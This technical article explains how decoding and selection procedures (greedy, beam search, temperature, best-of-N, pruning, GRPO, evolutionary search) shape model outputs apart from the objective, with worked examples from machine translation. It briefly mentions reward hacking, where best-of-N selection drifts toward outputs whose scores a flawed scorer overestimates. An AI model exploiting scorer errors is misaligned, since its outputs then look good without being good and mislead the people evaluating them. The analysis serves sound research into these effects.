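# Output traits created by the search procedure rather than the objective being optimized

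## Objectives, models and search procedures

A search artifact is a trait of an AI system's output that comes from how the system searched for the output rather than from what the search was meant to find. The output may be a paragraph, a computer program or an engineering design. In each case, people chose a quantity to maximize, called the objective, and a procedure for maximizing it.

A translation system might drop half a sentence for several reasons. Its builders may have chosen the wrong objective, since they designed it to find the most probable translation and a short text can be more probable than a complete one. The model may assign the wrong probabilities. Or the full translation may have been the higher-scoring one, but the search discarded it after three words because its opening scored poorly. Each of these faults produces the same output but needs a different fix.

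### From probabilities to text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication, where the bar means "given":

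P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The model outputs this list of probabilities, not a word. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that choosing a word is a separate decision problem. Decoding is any rule that makes this choice and so turns the probabilities into text.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast and deterministic, but it scores only the next token, so its choice may lead to poor continuations.

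Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. If every draw uses the model's unaltered probabilities, each complete text appears with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Even the text made of the most probable token at every step is then rarely drawn. If that token always has probability 0.45, ten in a row come up about once in 2,900 attempts.

Most systems adjust the probabilities before drawing a token. A temperature below 1 sharpens them, and a temperature above 1 flattens them. As temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%.

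Beam search builds several partial texts at once. At each step it extends every partial text by every possible token, ranks the results by their probability so far, keeps the best few and drops the rest. The number it keeps is the beam width, and dropping candidates before they are complete is called pruning. Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding. The search never returns to a pruned text, however good its continuation would have been. Beam search is still suited to translation and speech recognition, where the input largely fixes the output, but according to Aboulalaâ, conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned it by 2026.

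Best-of-N draws N complete texts and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such methods, defines it for any generation method and any scoring function. The scorer may be a reward model, which is typically trained to predict human ratings, or a verifier, which estimates whether an answer is correct. A process reward model rates single reasoning steps, so a system can also use it to prune partial answers by rating instead of by probability.

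### Procedures that learn or breed

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the model. The system samples outputs, called rollouts, from the model, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the model to make well-rewarded outputs more probable. Then it samples again from the altered model.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, trains a model by comparing its answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2026) describes the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model writes several answers, and a scorer rewards each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Tokens in above-average answers become more probable, and tokens in below-average answers become less probable. If every answer earns the same reward, the comparison doesn't make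 any token more or less probable. Clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability.

The objective here is the reward. The computer optimizes a loss, which includes the reward along with the comparison within the group, the clipping, and a rule for averaging over long and short answers. Two teams can pursue the same reward with different losses, so the loss counts as part of the search procedure.

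Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and improves it by repeated variation and selection, as *PathWise* and many textbooks put it. 

*PathWise* (2026) is a paper on designing problem-solving rules with language models. In such work, the language model varies the candidate rules, and ordinary code scores them and selects among them. A candidate's score is called its fitness.

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a loop in which the objective, model and search procedure are easy to distinguish. One of their tasks is to find a short route through a set of cities, and fitness is the inverse of the route's length. The loop starts from a fixed set of scored routes and runs for 30 generations. In each generation, it selects the best 20% of routes as possible parents, draws parents from this group in proportion to their fitness, and prompts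 a language model for ten new routes based on them. It then removes duplicates, adds the new routes to the population and keeps only the fittest, up to the maximum population size. Older evolutionary algorithms follow the same steps but create new candidates through random changes instead of a language model.

### One small tree

A model of two-token texts is enough to show how far search procedures can diverge. The first token is A or B. The second is x, y or z after A, and u or v after B.

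| Text | First token | Second token, given the first | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| A y | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| A z | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| B u | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B v | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding starts with A, which has probability 0.6 against 0.4 for B, and ends with a text of probability 0.20. Beam search of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step, compares all five texts after the second, and returns B u, which has probability 0.36 and is the mode, the single most probable complete text. Greedy decoding has made a search error, meaning that it failed to find the output that scores highest under the objective. Sampling starts with A 60% of the time and returns B u 36% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes B u rarer here, because it pushes the first draw further toward A.

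Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), a widely used tutorial, has almost the same tree with English words. After "The", greedy decoding picks "nice" and then "woman", with a combined probability of 0.2, while beam search of width 2 finds "dog has" at 0.36. Beam search often returns the same text as greedy decoding, and in a longer tree it can return a less probable one, because it can prune the greedy path midway and keep only candidates with improbable continuations. The tutorial's claim that beam search always finds a more probable text than greedy decoding is therefore slightly too strong.

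### Three sources of a trait

The tree has one model and three behaviours, so the model alone cannot explain the output. In research on decoding, *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) defines a text generator as a model paired with a rule for selecting tokens. In evolutionary search, *EvoX* (2026) separates the evaluator, the search strategy and the language model that writes candidates. An output trait can therefore come from the objective, the model or the procedure, and researchers can tell these sources apart by changing one and holding the other two fixed.

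Write T(o, m, s) for how often a trait appears under objective o, model m and search procedure s.

- A search artifact is a trait for which T changes when s changes. "Opens with A" is one in the tree: greedy decoding produces it every time and beam search of width 2 never does.
- An objective effect is a trait for which T changes when o changes. Run best-of-20 on the tree with the model's own probability as the scorer, and it nearly always returns B u. Swap in a scorer that gives its top mark to A x, and A x nearly always comes out.
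- A model effect is a trait that the model already has, or that its errors cause, so that T changes when m changes. Sampled texts open with A 60% of the time because the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Retrain it to give A 0.9, and the share rises to 90%.
- An interaction is a case in which the effect of one source depends on another. The change in T from s to s′ is then different under m and under m′.

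The model and the search procedure can easily interact. If A had one strong continuation with probability 0.9, giving the full sequence a probability of 0.54, greedy decoding and beam search would both return it, and the artifact would disappear without a change to either procedure. Garcés Arias and colleagues similarly note that a better model can change which tokens truncation excludes, and that a different cutoff can restore excluded tokens under the same model. A finding that "beam search causes X" therefore always depends on an unstated condition about the models tested.

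A search procedure can affect the traits of an output for two reasons, and the tree has an example of each. The procedure may miss the best output, as greedy decoding does when it misses B u. There may also be a tie. Once greedy decoding has chosen A, the three continuations are equally probable, and something incidental, such as their order in the vocabulary, determines which one appears. Better search would find the output that was missed but would not resolve a tie between equally good outputs. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about training neural networks. If the loss has a single lowest point, the choice of training algorithm affects only how quickly training reaches it. If the loss has many, as it does for neural networks, the algorithm also affects which one training reaches, and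 the resulting networks can behave differently.

Plain sampling fits the scheme less neatly than the other procedures because it draws outputs according to the model's probabilities instead of maximizing something. Comparing two beam widths changes only the search, whereas comparing beam search with sampling also changes whether anything is maximized. The second comparison is still useful because both procedures use the same model and no outside reward, but a difference between their outputs may come from seeking high probability at all rather than from the particular way beam search does it.

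### Four study designs

Some traits follow from the definition of a procedure and can be derived without an experiment. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) proved that greedy decoding is the exact solution to a different problem, which is to maximize the log-probability of the text minus λ times a penalty, as λ grows without limit. The penalty is the sum, over all steps, of the squared gap in log-probability between the chosen token and the most probable one. In the tree, B u has a penalty of about 0.16 because it starts with the less probable token, and the A texts have no penalty. Once λ passes about 3.6, an A text scores highest. Such a derivation applies to every model that meets its assumptions, but it cannot show how large the effect is in real systems.

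The theorem also reveals an ambiguity in the definitions. If greedy decoding is exact search for a penalized objective, then "opens with A" could count as an effect of the objective. The label depends on the objective that the builders declared. If they asked for the most probable text, the penalty was not part of their objective, so its effects count as effects of the search.

Another design compares the ordinary procedure's output with the true optimum. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) use this comparison to analyze machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. If the ordinary procedure misses the highest-scoring output, that is a search error. If the highest-scoring output is itself bad, better search will not help, and the fault lies with the model or with the choice of probability as the objective. If B u were gibberish, for example, greedy decoding would avoid it only through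 a search error, and a wider beam would make the output worse. The comparison can separate search errors from faults in the model or objective, but only where researchers can compute the optimum. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, for instance, had to use a weaker test.

That 2025 paper counts a search error only when the correct transcript was more probable than the one the system returned. It therefore misses cases where the correct transcript was no more probable than the returned one, but a third transcript was more probable than both.

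The most direct design changes the search procedure while keeping the objective and the model fixed. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolves small control programs for mobile networks, uses this design to compare repeated prompting, evolution from scratch and evolution from ready-made programs. Every run gets 64 proposals from the same language model, with the same task prompt, evaluator and rule for picking the final program, so any systematic difference must come from the search or the programs it started with. Zhang and colleagues instead vary the language model across 15 systems and keep the fitness function, selection rule and starting population fixed, which isolates model effects. Changing one factor at a time can show that it causes a trait under the conditions tested, but not whether the trait would persist if the other factors changed.

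Finally, researchers can run a procedure on an uninformative objective, one whose values are random. Such an objective favours no kind of output, so any consistent tendency must come from the procedure, the model or the starting point. An optimizer has structural bias if it tends towards some regions of the search space regardless of the objective, and random values make this bias visible. Lambert recommends a related control for rejection sampling, a method that trains a model on its own best-scored answers. The experimenter also trains a second copy of the model on answers picked at random. If the main model does no better than this copy, the scorer added no useful signal. A run on random values can reveal a procedure's tendencies, but not how much of them remains once the objective is informative.

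## What temperature, best-of-N and pruning do by calculation alone

Some effects of a search procedure follow from its definition, whatever the model has learned. For temperature, best-of-N and pruning, these effects are simple enough to work out on paper, and the results give a baseline for judging experiments.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Temperature T replaces the probability p(w) of each possible next token w with

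p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ_v p(v)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1/2 the exponent is 2. The first tokens of the small tree, A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, become 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum gives 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 2 the exponent is 1/2 and the result is 0.55 and 0.45. The order of the tokens never changes, only the odds between them.

The formula works on one token at a time. It is tempting to think that it does the same to whole texts, so that T = 1/2 squares the probability of every complete text and rescales. That second operation produces a different distribution, known as the power distribution. In the tree the two come out like this:

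| Text | Model | Each token sharpened (T = 1/2) | Whole texts sharpened (power 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A x, A y and A z together | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.478 |
| B u | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.516 |
| B v | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

The same exponent makes B u, the most probable text, rarer under token sharpening and more common under whole-text sharpening. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a smaller gap. Texts with an uncertain opening start with a probability of 0.40, which whole-text sharpening cuts to 0.213 and token sharpening cuts only to 0.308.

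Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, trace the difference to the order of two operations. Whole-text sharpening raises each text's probability to a power and then adds up the results for texts that share an opening. Temperature adds first and then raises the sum to a power. Whole-text sharpening gives 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for A and 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.131 for B, so B wins. Temperature gives 0.6² = 0.36 for A and 0.4² = 0.16 for B, so A wins. Compared with temperature, whole-text sharpening favors a token with one strong continuation over a token with many weak ones. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the general form, in which the odds between two tokens differ under the two schemes by a factor that depends on how concentrated their continuations are. In the tree, the measure of concentration is the sum of the squared continuation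 probabilities, which is 1/3 after A and 0.82 after B.

In the limit, the two distributions don't overlap, because a temperature near 0 returns only A texts and a very high power returns only B u. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, proves that the two can be almost disjoint even for strings of two tokens.

A trait of low-temperature text is therefore poor evidence about which complete texts have the highest probability under the model. The sampling procedure rescales probabilities at every step, which can favor texts that are less probable as a whole. Comparing this with whole-text sharpening is harder on a real model than on a tree, because exact whole-text sharpening requires a sum over every possible text. Practical samplers approximate it, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that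 they miss the target distribution with realistic amounts of computation, so they presumably introduce artifacts of their own.

### How far best-of-N can move an output

Suppose a model's outputs have scores with density f, and let F(s) be the share of outputs that score s or less. The best of n independent outputs scores s or less only if all n do, which has probability F(s)^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winning score:

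n F(s)^(n−1) f(s)

Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by n F^(n−1), where F is the share of the model's outputs that it beats, so the change depends only on the output's rank. At n = 16, half of all winners come from the top 4.2% of outputs. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64 about half come from the top 1%, which hardly affects the averages people use to evaluate scorers.

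Since u cannot exceed 1, best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable, and the same limit applies to traits. If 0.1% of outputs contain a certain error, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 1.6%, however bad the scorer is.

The usual measure of the total change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over outputs of the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. Here that is log n plus (n − 1) times the winner's average log u. The average log u is −1/n, which leaves

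log n − (n − 1)/n

or 1.84 nats at n = 16 (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). A typical winner is then about six times as probable as it was under the model. Neither the scorer nor the task appears in the formula.

The formula is an upper bound, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved, although researchers had long quoted it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer that prefers 1. Best-of-16 returns 1 almost every time, and the divergence is 0.69 nats. It can't go higher, because the probability of 1 can only double, from 0.5 to 1. The formula overestimates the divergence here because the 16 draws contain many repeats. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is close to exact for long texts,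 which almost never repeat.

### The inflated maximum

When a scorer makes errors, picking the highest score favors outputs whose scores are too high. If true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the scorer adds an independent standard normal error, the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × √2, or about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, or about 1.25.

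| n | Winning score | True quality of the winner | Divergence (upper bound, nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

The overestimate grows with n, but so does true quality, so inflation alone is a reason to distrust the winning score but not to draw fewer candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same drift in models that control robots, where selection increasingly favours actions with over-optimistic scores as the number of candidates grows. Whether this does harm depends on the kind of error. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error that adds the same amount to every score is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking.

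Gui and colleagues analyze the limit of infinite n, assuming that quality has an upper bound and that the error is independent of quality. A very high score can come from a very good output or a very large error, and the shape of the error distribution determines which is more likely.

- With normal errors, each further unit of error is less likely than the one before. High quality becomes the better explanation, and the winner's quality climbs to the ceiling.
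- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off at a constant rate, each further unit costs the same. A huge score is no more informative than a large one, and quality levels off below the ceiling.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of a Student-t distribution, a further unit of error costs almost nothing. Extreme scores stop carrying information, and quality sinks back to the average of an unselected output.

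In the heavy-tailed case, quality returns to the average but doesn't fall below it. Selection does worse than picking at random only if the errors favour bad outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that this can happen even with normally distributed errors, if the errors vary most on poor outputs, because those outputs then supply most of the extreme scores. In one simulated failure of this kind, the scorer's rank accuracy was still 0.83, so a scorer can rank ordinary pairs of outputs well and still be unreliable among the highest scores. Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in real pools of answers scored by learned reward models. They occurred only in code generation, apart from one case in mathematics where the scorer saw the answers without the questions.

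The turning point can be very sensitive to the spread of the errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the scores of correct and wrong answers as two normal distributions with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

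n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 7 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 3,000 when theirs is 1.25. Two scorers that look similar in a small test could therefore need very different values of N. The formula is a leading-order approximation, so these figures show only rough size. Beam search with a noisy scorer has a related limit, a critical width beyond which a wider beam makes results worse.

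### Traits that come along with the score

Selection also shifts traits that are merely correlated with the score. If a trait has a linear relation to the score, with correlation ρ, the winner's trait shifts on average by ρ times the distance of the winner's score above the mean, with both measured in standard deviations. For ρ = 0.3 and n = 16, the shift is 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53 standard deviations. If the trait is length and its standard deviation is 100 words, best-of-16 returns answers that are 53 words longer on average. The increase is 31 words at n = 4 and 97 words at n = 1,000. With a correlation of −0.3, answers would be shorter by the same amounts.

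The scorer determines whether best-of-N makes answers longer or shorter, and N determines by how much. By the definitions already given, the extra length is both a search artifact, since it changes with N, and an objective effect, since it changes with the scorer. An experimenter who varies only N will see length rise and may conclude that best-of-N causes long answers, even though another scorer could have made them shorter.

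### Selection without information

The direction in which best-of-N shifts the output comes entirely from the scorer. If the scorer gives every sample a fresh random number, each of the N samples is equally likely to win whatever it contains, so the returned text is an ordinary draw from the model for any N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reaches this result through soft best-of-N, which picks among the samples at random but favours high scores. When the influence of the score is set to zero, soft best-of-N is equivalent to sampling from the original model.

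The noise has to be drawn anew for each sample. Suppose a scorer instead gave every copy of a text the same random number. In the tree, with N very large, all five texts would turn up among the samples, and the one with the highest number would always be selected. Averaged over many such scorers, each text would be selected a fifth of the time, so B v would rise from 4% to 20%. The effect fades when copies are rare, as they are in long texts, but in small search spaces it matters whether "random scores" are drawn per sample or per text.

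Pruning selects repeatedly while the texts are still being generated, and it affects the output even when the scores are random. Suppose a search starts with four partial texts, samples four continuations of each, keeps four of the 16 at random, and repeats. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) analyses how often a candidate leaves no descendants under a rule of this form. In each round of the example, a candidate has a 27% chance of leaving none, and any two survivors have a 3/15, or one in five, chance of sharing a parent. The chance that two survivors descend from the same original text is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, after ten rounds and about 99% after twenty.

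Each survivor is still a typical sample, because its tokens were drawn from the model and the pruning didn't depend on them. But the survivors of one run share their opening. If the model starts 60% of its texts with A, then after many rounds all four survivors start with the same letter, and in 60% of runs that letter is A. A researcher who collects one text per run will therefore miss the loss of variety, which is visible only when comparing texts from the same run.

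Practical methods prune by informative weights, which usually makes distinct openings disappear faster than random pruning would. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) describes this loss in language models. Each time the method drops some candidates and copies others, the number of distinct openings can fall but never rise, so many candidates may represent few independent lines. Statisticians know the same problem from particle filters, which track many simulated paths at once. In an example with 100 paths, *Scalable Bayesian inference for time-discretised Markov jump processes via exchangeable particle Gibbs* (2026) traces the paths backwards and finds that most share the same early history. Random pruning is the baseline for such cases, because it produces some shared ancestry even when the scores carry no information.

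### A correct guide that loses the best path

Pruning can also throw away the best output when the scorer makes no mistakes. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, construct a case. The outputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the model chooses every digit with equal probability. For strings of length 20, the rewards are:

- 1, if the first digit is 0 and the last ten digits are all 0;
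- 1/512, if the first digit is 1;
- 0 otherwise.

Beam search ranks partial strings by their value, the average reward of the completions the model would write. These values are exact. Throughout the first ten digits, a string that starts with 1 has a value of 1/512, because every completion earns that amount. A string that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, because it earns nothing unless the first ten digits are followed by ten zeros in a row, which happens once in 1,024 tries. Strings that start with 1 therefore rank higher, and by the tenth digit there are 512 of them, enough to fill any beam of width 512 or less. The search drops every string that starts with 0, so it ends with a reward of 1/512 even though a reward of 1 was available.

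For strings of length H, the beam width at which this still happens is 2^(H/2 − 1), so it doubles with every two digits added. Sampling strings in proportion to their reward does far better, earning at least 1/3 on average. Beam search fails here because it is guided by average value, which is the right guide for sampling. People often use average value in beam search because they can estimate it from sample completions. If the guide were the reward of the best possible completion, a beam of width 1 would find the optimum, but that guide is much harder to obtain. The example proves that the failure can occur, but its rewards were chosen to produce it, so it doesn't show how often real tasks look like this.

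### Is the distinction arbitrary?

A general objection to calling any of these effects search artifacts is that any procedure can be redescribed as the exact maximization of some other objective, as the theorem of Meister, Vieira and Cotterell does for greedy decoding. On this view, attributing an effect to the search and attributing it to the objective are two descriptions of the same fact. The simplest such objective gives 1 to whatever the procedure returns and 0 to everything else, but there are more natural ones. At each step, temperature sampling maximizes the average log-probability plus T times the entropy. Beam search can be described as a search for texts that spread information evenly. Evolution at high mutation rates, where sturdy candidates can displace fitter but fragile ones ("survival of the flattest"), can be described as a search for robustness.

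Best-of-N can be redescribed exactly as optimizing an objective. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard objective for training language models, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The distribution that maximizes it is proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/β), where p(y) is the original probability of output y and r(y) is its reward. If the reward is log u, where u is the share of the model's outputs that y beats, and β is 1/(N − 1), this distribution is proportional to p(y) u^(N−1), which is the best-of-N distribution when outputs don't repeat. N therefore sets the strength of the KL penalty in this objective, as well as the number of samples in the search.

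The reply for greedy decoding works here too. We can keep the objective that the builders stated and change the procedure. If they asked for high scores from a certain scorer, that objective stays the same when N goes from 4 to 16, or when they replace best-of-N with another method. The altered objective's penalty changes with N, and its reward changes whenever someone retrains the model, because u is a rank among the model's own outputs. The altered objective therefore describes what one procedure did with one model, and it has to be worked out again after every change. The stated objective can be held fixed while other things vary, as a controlled comparison requires.

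Best-of-N and penalized reward maximization often produce nearly the same results. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared the two on randomly generated distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between their results never exceeded 0.01 nats for any N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) proved that for long sequences in which each step depends on the last, the difference per step shrinks to zero if N grows exponentially with length, though the total difference may not. For single outputs with continuous rewards, they found that the two methods coincide if and only if the log of the rank increases linearly with the reward. When that condition holds, no trait of the output can come from the choice between the two methods.

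The search method can change how often a bad output is returned, even when the scorer and the distance from the model stay the same. Wahi's paper contains a five-output example small enough to calculate in full. The scorer wrongly gives its top mark, 1.00, to an output with a true quality of 0.10, which the model produces 0.5% of the time. Best-of-16 returns this output 7.7% of the time. Penalized maximization returns it 11.3% of the time when the penalty is set so that it moves as far from the model as best-of-16 does (1.68 nats). Average true quality is almost the same, 0.63 against 0.62.

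Raising the bad output's score from 1 to 2, with all other scores fixed, leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-16 still returns that output 7.7% of the time. Penalized maximization responds to the size of scores as well as their order. At the same distance from the model, it now returns the bad output 38% of the time, and average quality drops to 0.41. Both methods use the same model and stated objective, so the gap of about 31 points comes from the choice of procedure. The effect of the inflated score depends on the method, which is an interaction in the sense defined earlier. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds a similar split in theory, with best-of-n avoiding the severe failures that penalized training is vulnerable to for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

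The objection still has some force when the stated objective is vague. A team may choose N = 16 because it wants good scores without straying far from the original model. The penalty is then part of the team's objective, so its effects come from the objective rather than the search. The measured rates of 7.7% and 38% would be the same under either label. If nobody stated an objective, the difference between two procedures is still a fact about the system, but there is no basis for calling one the faithful search and the other the source of the artifact.

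## Exact search as a yardstick in machine translation

Neural translation systems of the 2010s aimed to find the most probable translation of a sentence under the model. Beam search was the standard method, but nobody knew how often it found that translation, because there were too many candidates to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to identify the most probable translation without checking every candidate, and it was a far worse translation than what beam search had been returning.

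### Finding the most probable translation

Stahlberg and Byrne's method relies on the fact that a partial translation can only lose probability as it grows, because each further token multiplies its probability by a number below 1. They first run ordinary beam search and use the probability of its translation as a threshold. They then follow one branch of partial translations at a time and abandon it as soon as its probability drops below the threshold. Whenever they find a more probable complete translation, its probability becomes the new threshold. No abandoned branch can contain the mode, the most probable translation, so the search always ends with it.

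In the small tree from earlier, greedy decoding sets the initial threshold at 0.20. The search must explore the B branch because B alone has a probability of 0.4, which is above that threshold. There it finds B u, raises the threshold to 0.36, and discards B v, which has a probability of 0.04. On real models, exact search is too slow for a working translation system but fast enough for an experiment.

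Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English news sentences into German with a Transformer, the type of neural network that modern language models use. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Length (human translation = 1) | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.58% | 0% |
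| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.68% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker. Widening the beam to 100 made the search take ten times as long, and 53.62% of sentences still had search errors.

Beam search of width 10 never returned an empty translation, so it made a search error on every sentence whose most probable translation under the model was empty. These sentences account for about nine in ten of its search errors. The system produced fluent German of normal length because its search failed, so the normal length is a welcome artifact of the search.

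The mode was empty most often for long sentences, and almost always for those above 40 tokens. A larger Transformer had fewer empty modes (25.8%), while two other types of network had 41.2% and 47.7%.

When beam search misses the most probable translations, the benefit extends beyond the top result. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared the ten most probable translations of each sentence with the ten that beam search returned. On a quality scale where 0 is average, the ten most probable scored −75 and beam search's ten scored +19. Both lists were ordered about equally well, so beam search helped by finding better candidates rather than by ranking them better.

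### Why wider beams shorten translations

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, give figures that show how this happens. In their German-to-English model, the end marker has an average log-probability of −9.41 as the first token, or about 1 in 12,000. Many other first tokens are more probable, so a narrow beam drops the empty translation at the first step. A beam of several hundred may keep it. If it does, the empty translation's probability stays fixed because it gets no more tokens, while unfinished candidates lose probability with each token added.

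The words of the human translation have an average log-probability of −0.51, or a probability of 60% each. A 20-word translation then has a total log-probability of −10.2, which makes it less than half as probable as the empty one. At these averages, the empty translation is more probable whenever the full one has more than 18 words. With a beam width of 512, Shi and colleagues got empty translations for 52.5% of their 200 test sentences.

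Translations that stop early have the same advantage to a smaller degree, so output gets shorter as the beam widens. Quality scores also fall, because the translations leave out much of the source. Researchers call this the beam search curse. In English-to-French tests by Meister and colleagues, BLEU fell from 36.42 at width 5 to 32.83 at width 100 and 14.66 at width 500.

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) cites earlier findings that point to causes besides length: wide beams also return more copies of the source sentence and more translations with an improbable opening followed by an almost certain continuation.

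To test the role of length, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to the length of the beam search translation. Both methods then scored 37.0 BLEU, so better search did no harm at a given length. When restricted to the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9. These runs were so slow that they covered only 48.3% of the test set, probably the easier part. Setting only a minimum length, a quarter of the source length, was not enough, because many translations still came out at only 30% to 50% of the source length.

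### What length normalization repairs

The usual remedy is length normalization, which divides a translation's log-probability by its number of tokens. In Shi and colleagues' example, the empty translation's score stays at −9.41 while the 20-word translation's rises to −0.51, ranking it well above the empty one. Stahlberg and Byrne adapted exact search to this objective and ran it on the same 48.3% of sentences.

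| Search | BLEU, plain probability | BLEU, normalized | Length, plain | Length, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 | 0.74 | 1.03 |

Under the normalized objective, beam search and exact search produced translations of nearly equal length and quality. Beam search made a large difference only when the objective favored short translations, so the artifact depends on the objective.

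Normalization corrects only length. Both normalized results scored below the 37.0 of plain beam search, and Stahlberg and Byrne take this as a sign of a deeper fault in the model. Normalization also doesn't remove translations that repeat the source sentence, because they are already roughly the right length.

### Beam search as a preference for even information

Meister and colleagues asked what beam search does right. Their theorem about greedy decoding, described earlier, extends to wider beams. It uses surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token given everything before it. Beam search of width k returns the set Y of k texts that maximizes

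log P(Y) − λ Σ_t ( u_t(Y) − min u_t )²

as λ grows without limit. Here P(Y) is the product of the texts' probabilities, u_t(Y) is the sum of their surprisals at step t, and min u_t is the lowest sum that any k candidates available at that step could have. The penalty is zero only if the set follows the choices of beam search at every step.

They connect this penalty to uniform information density, a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence rather than concentrate it in one word. In an empty translation, all the surprisal is in the end marker.

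A simpler penalty from the same paper, the sum of the squared surprisals, shows how strong this effect can be. With the figures from Shi and colleagues, the empty translation has a penalty of 9.41², or about 89. A full translation of twenty words with a surprisal of 0.51 each has a penalty of about 5, so a λ of 0.01 is enough to make it score higher than the empty one.

In the experiments, exact search with the greedy version of the penalty came close to the BLEU of ordinary beam search. The penalties also helped wide beams. At width 500, the best setting raised BLEU from 14.66 to 36.35. So a preference of this kind is enough to make near-exact search usable.

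The evidence that evenness itself is responsible is weaker. The two penalties that measure evenness most directly, one through the variance of the surprisals and the other through differences between neighboring words, performed worst of those tested. Meister and colleagues suggest that the better ones probably did well because they also penalize any highly surprising token. Translations with more even surprisal did have higher BLEU scores, but this comparison came from varying λ. A higher λ also replaces empty translations with full ones, so length may explain much of the correlation.

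### Why is the most probable translation so bad?

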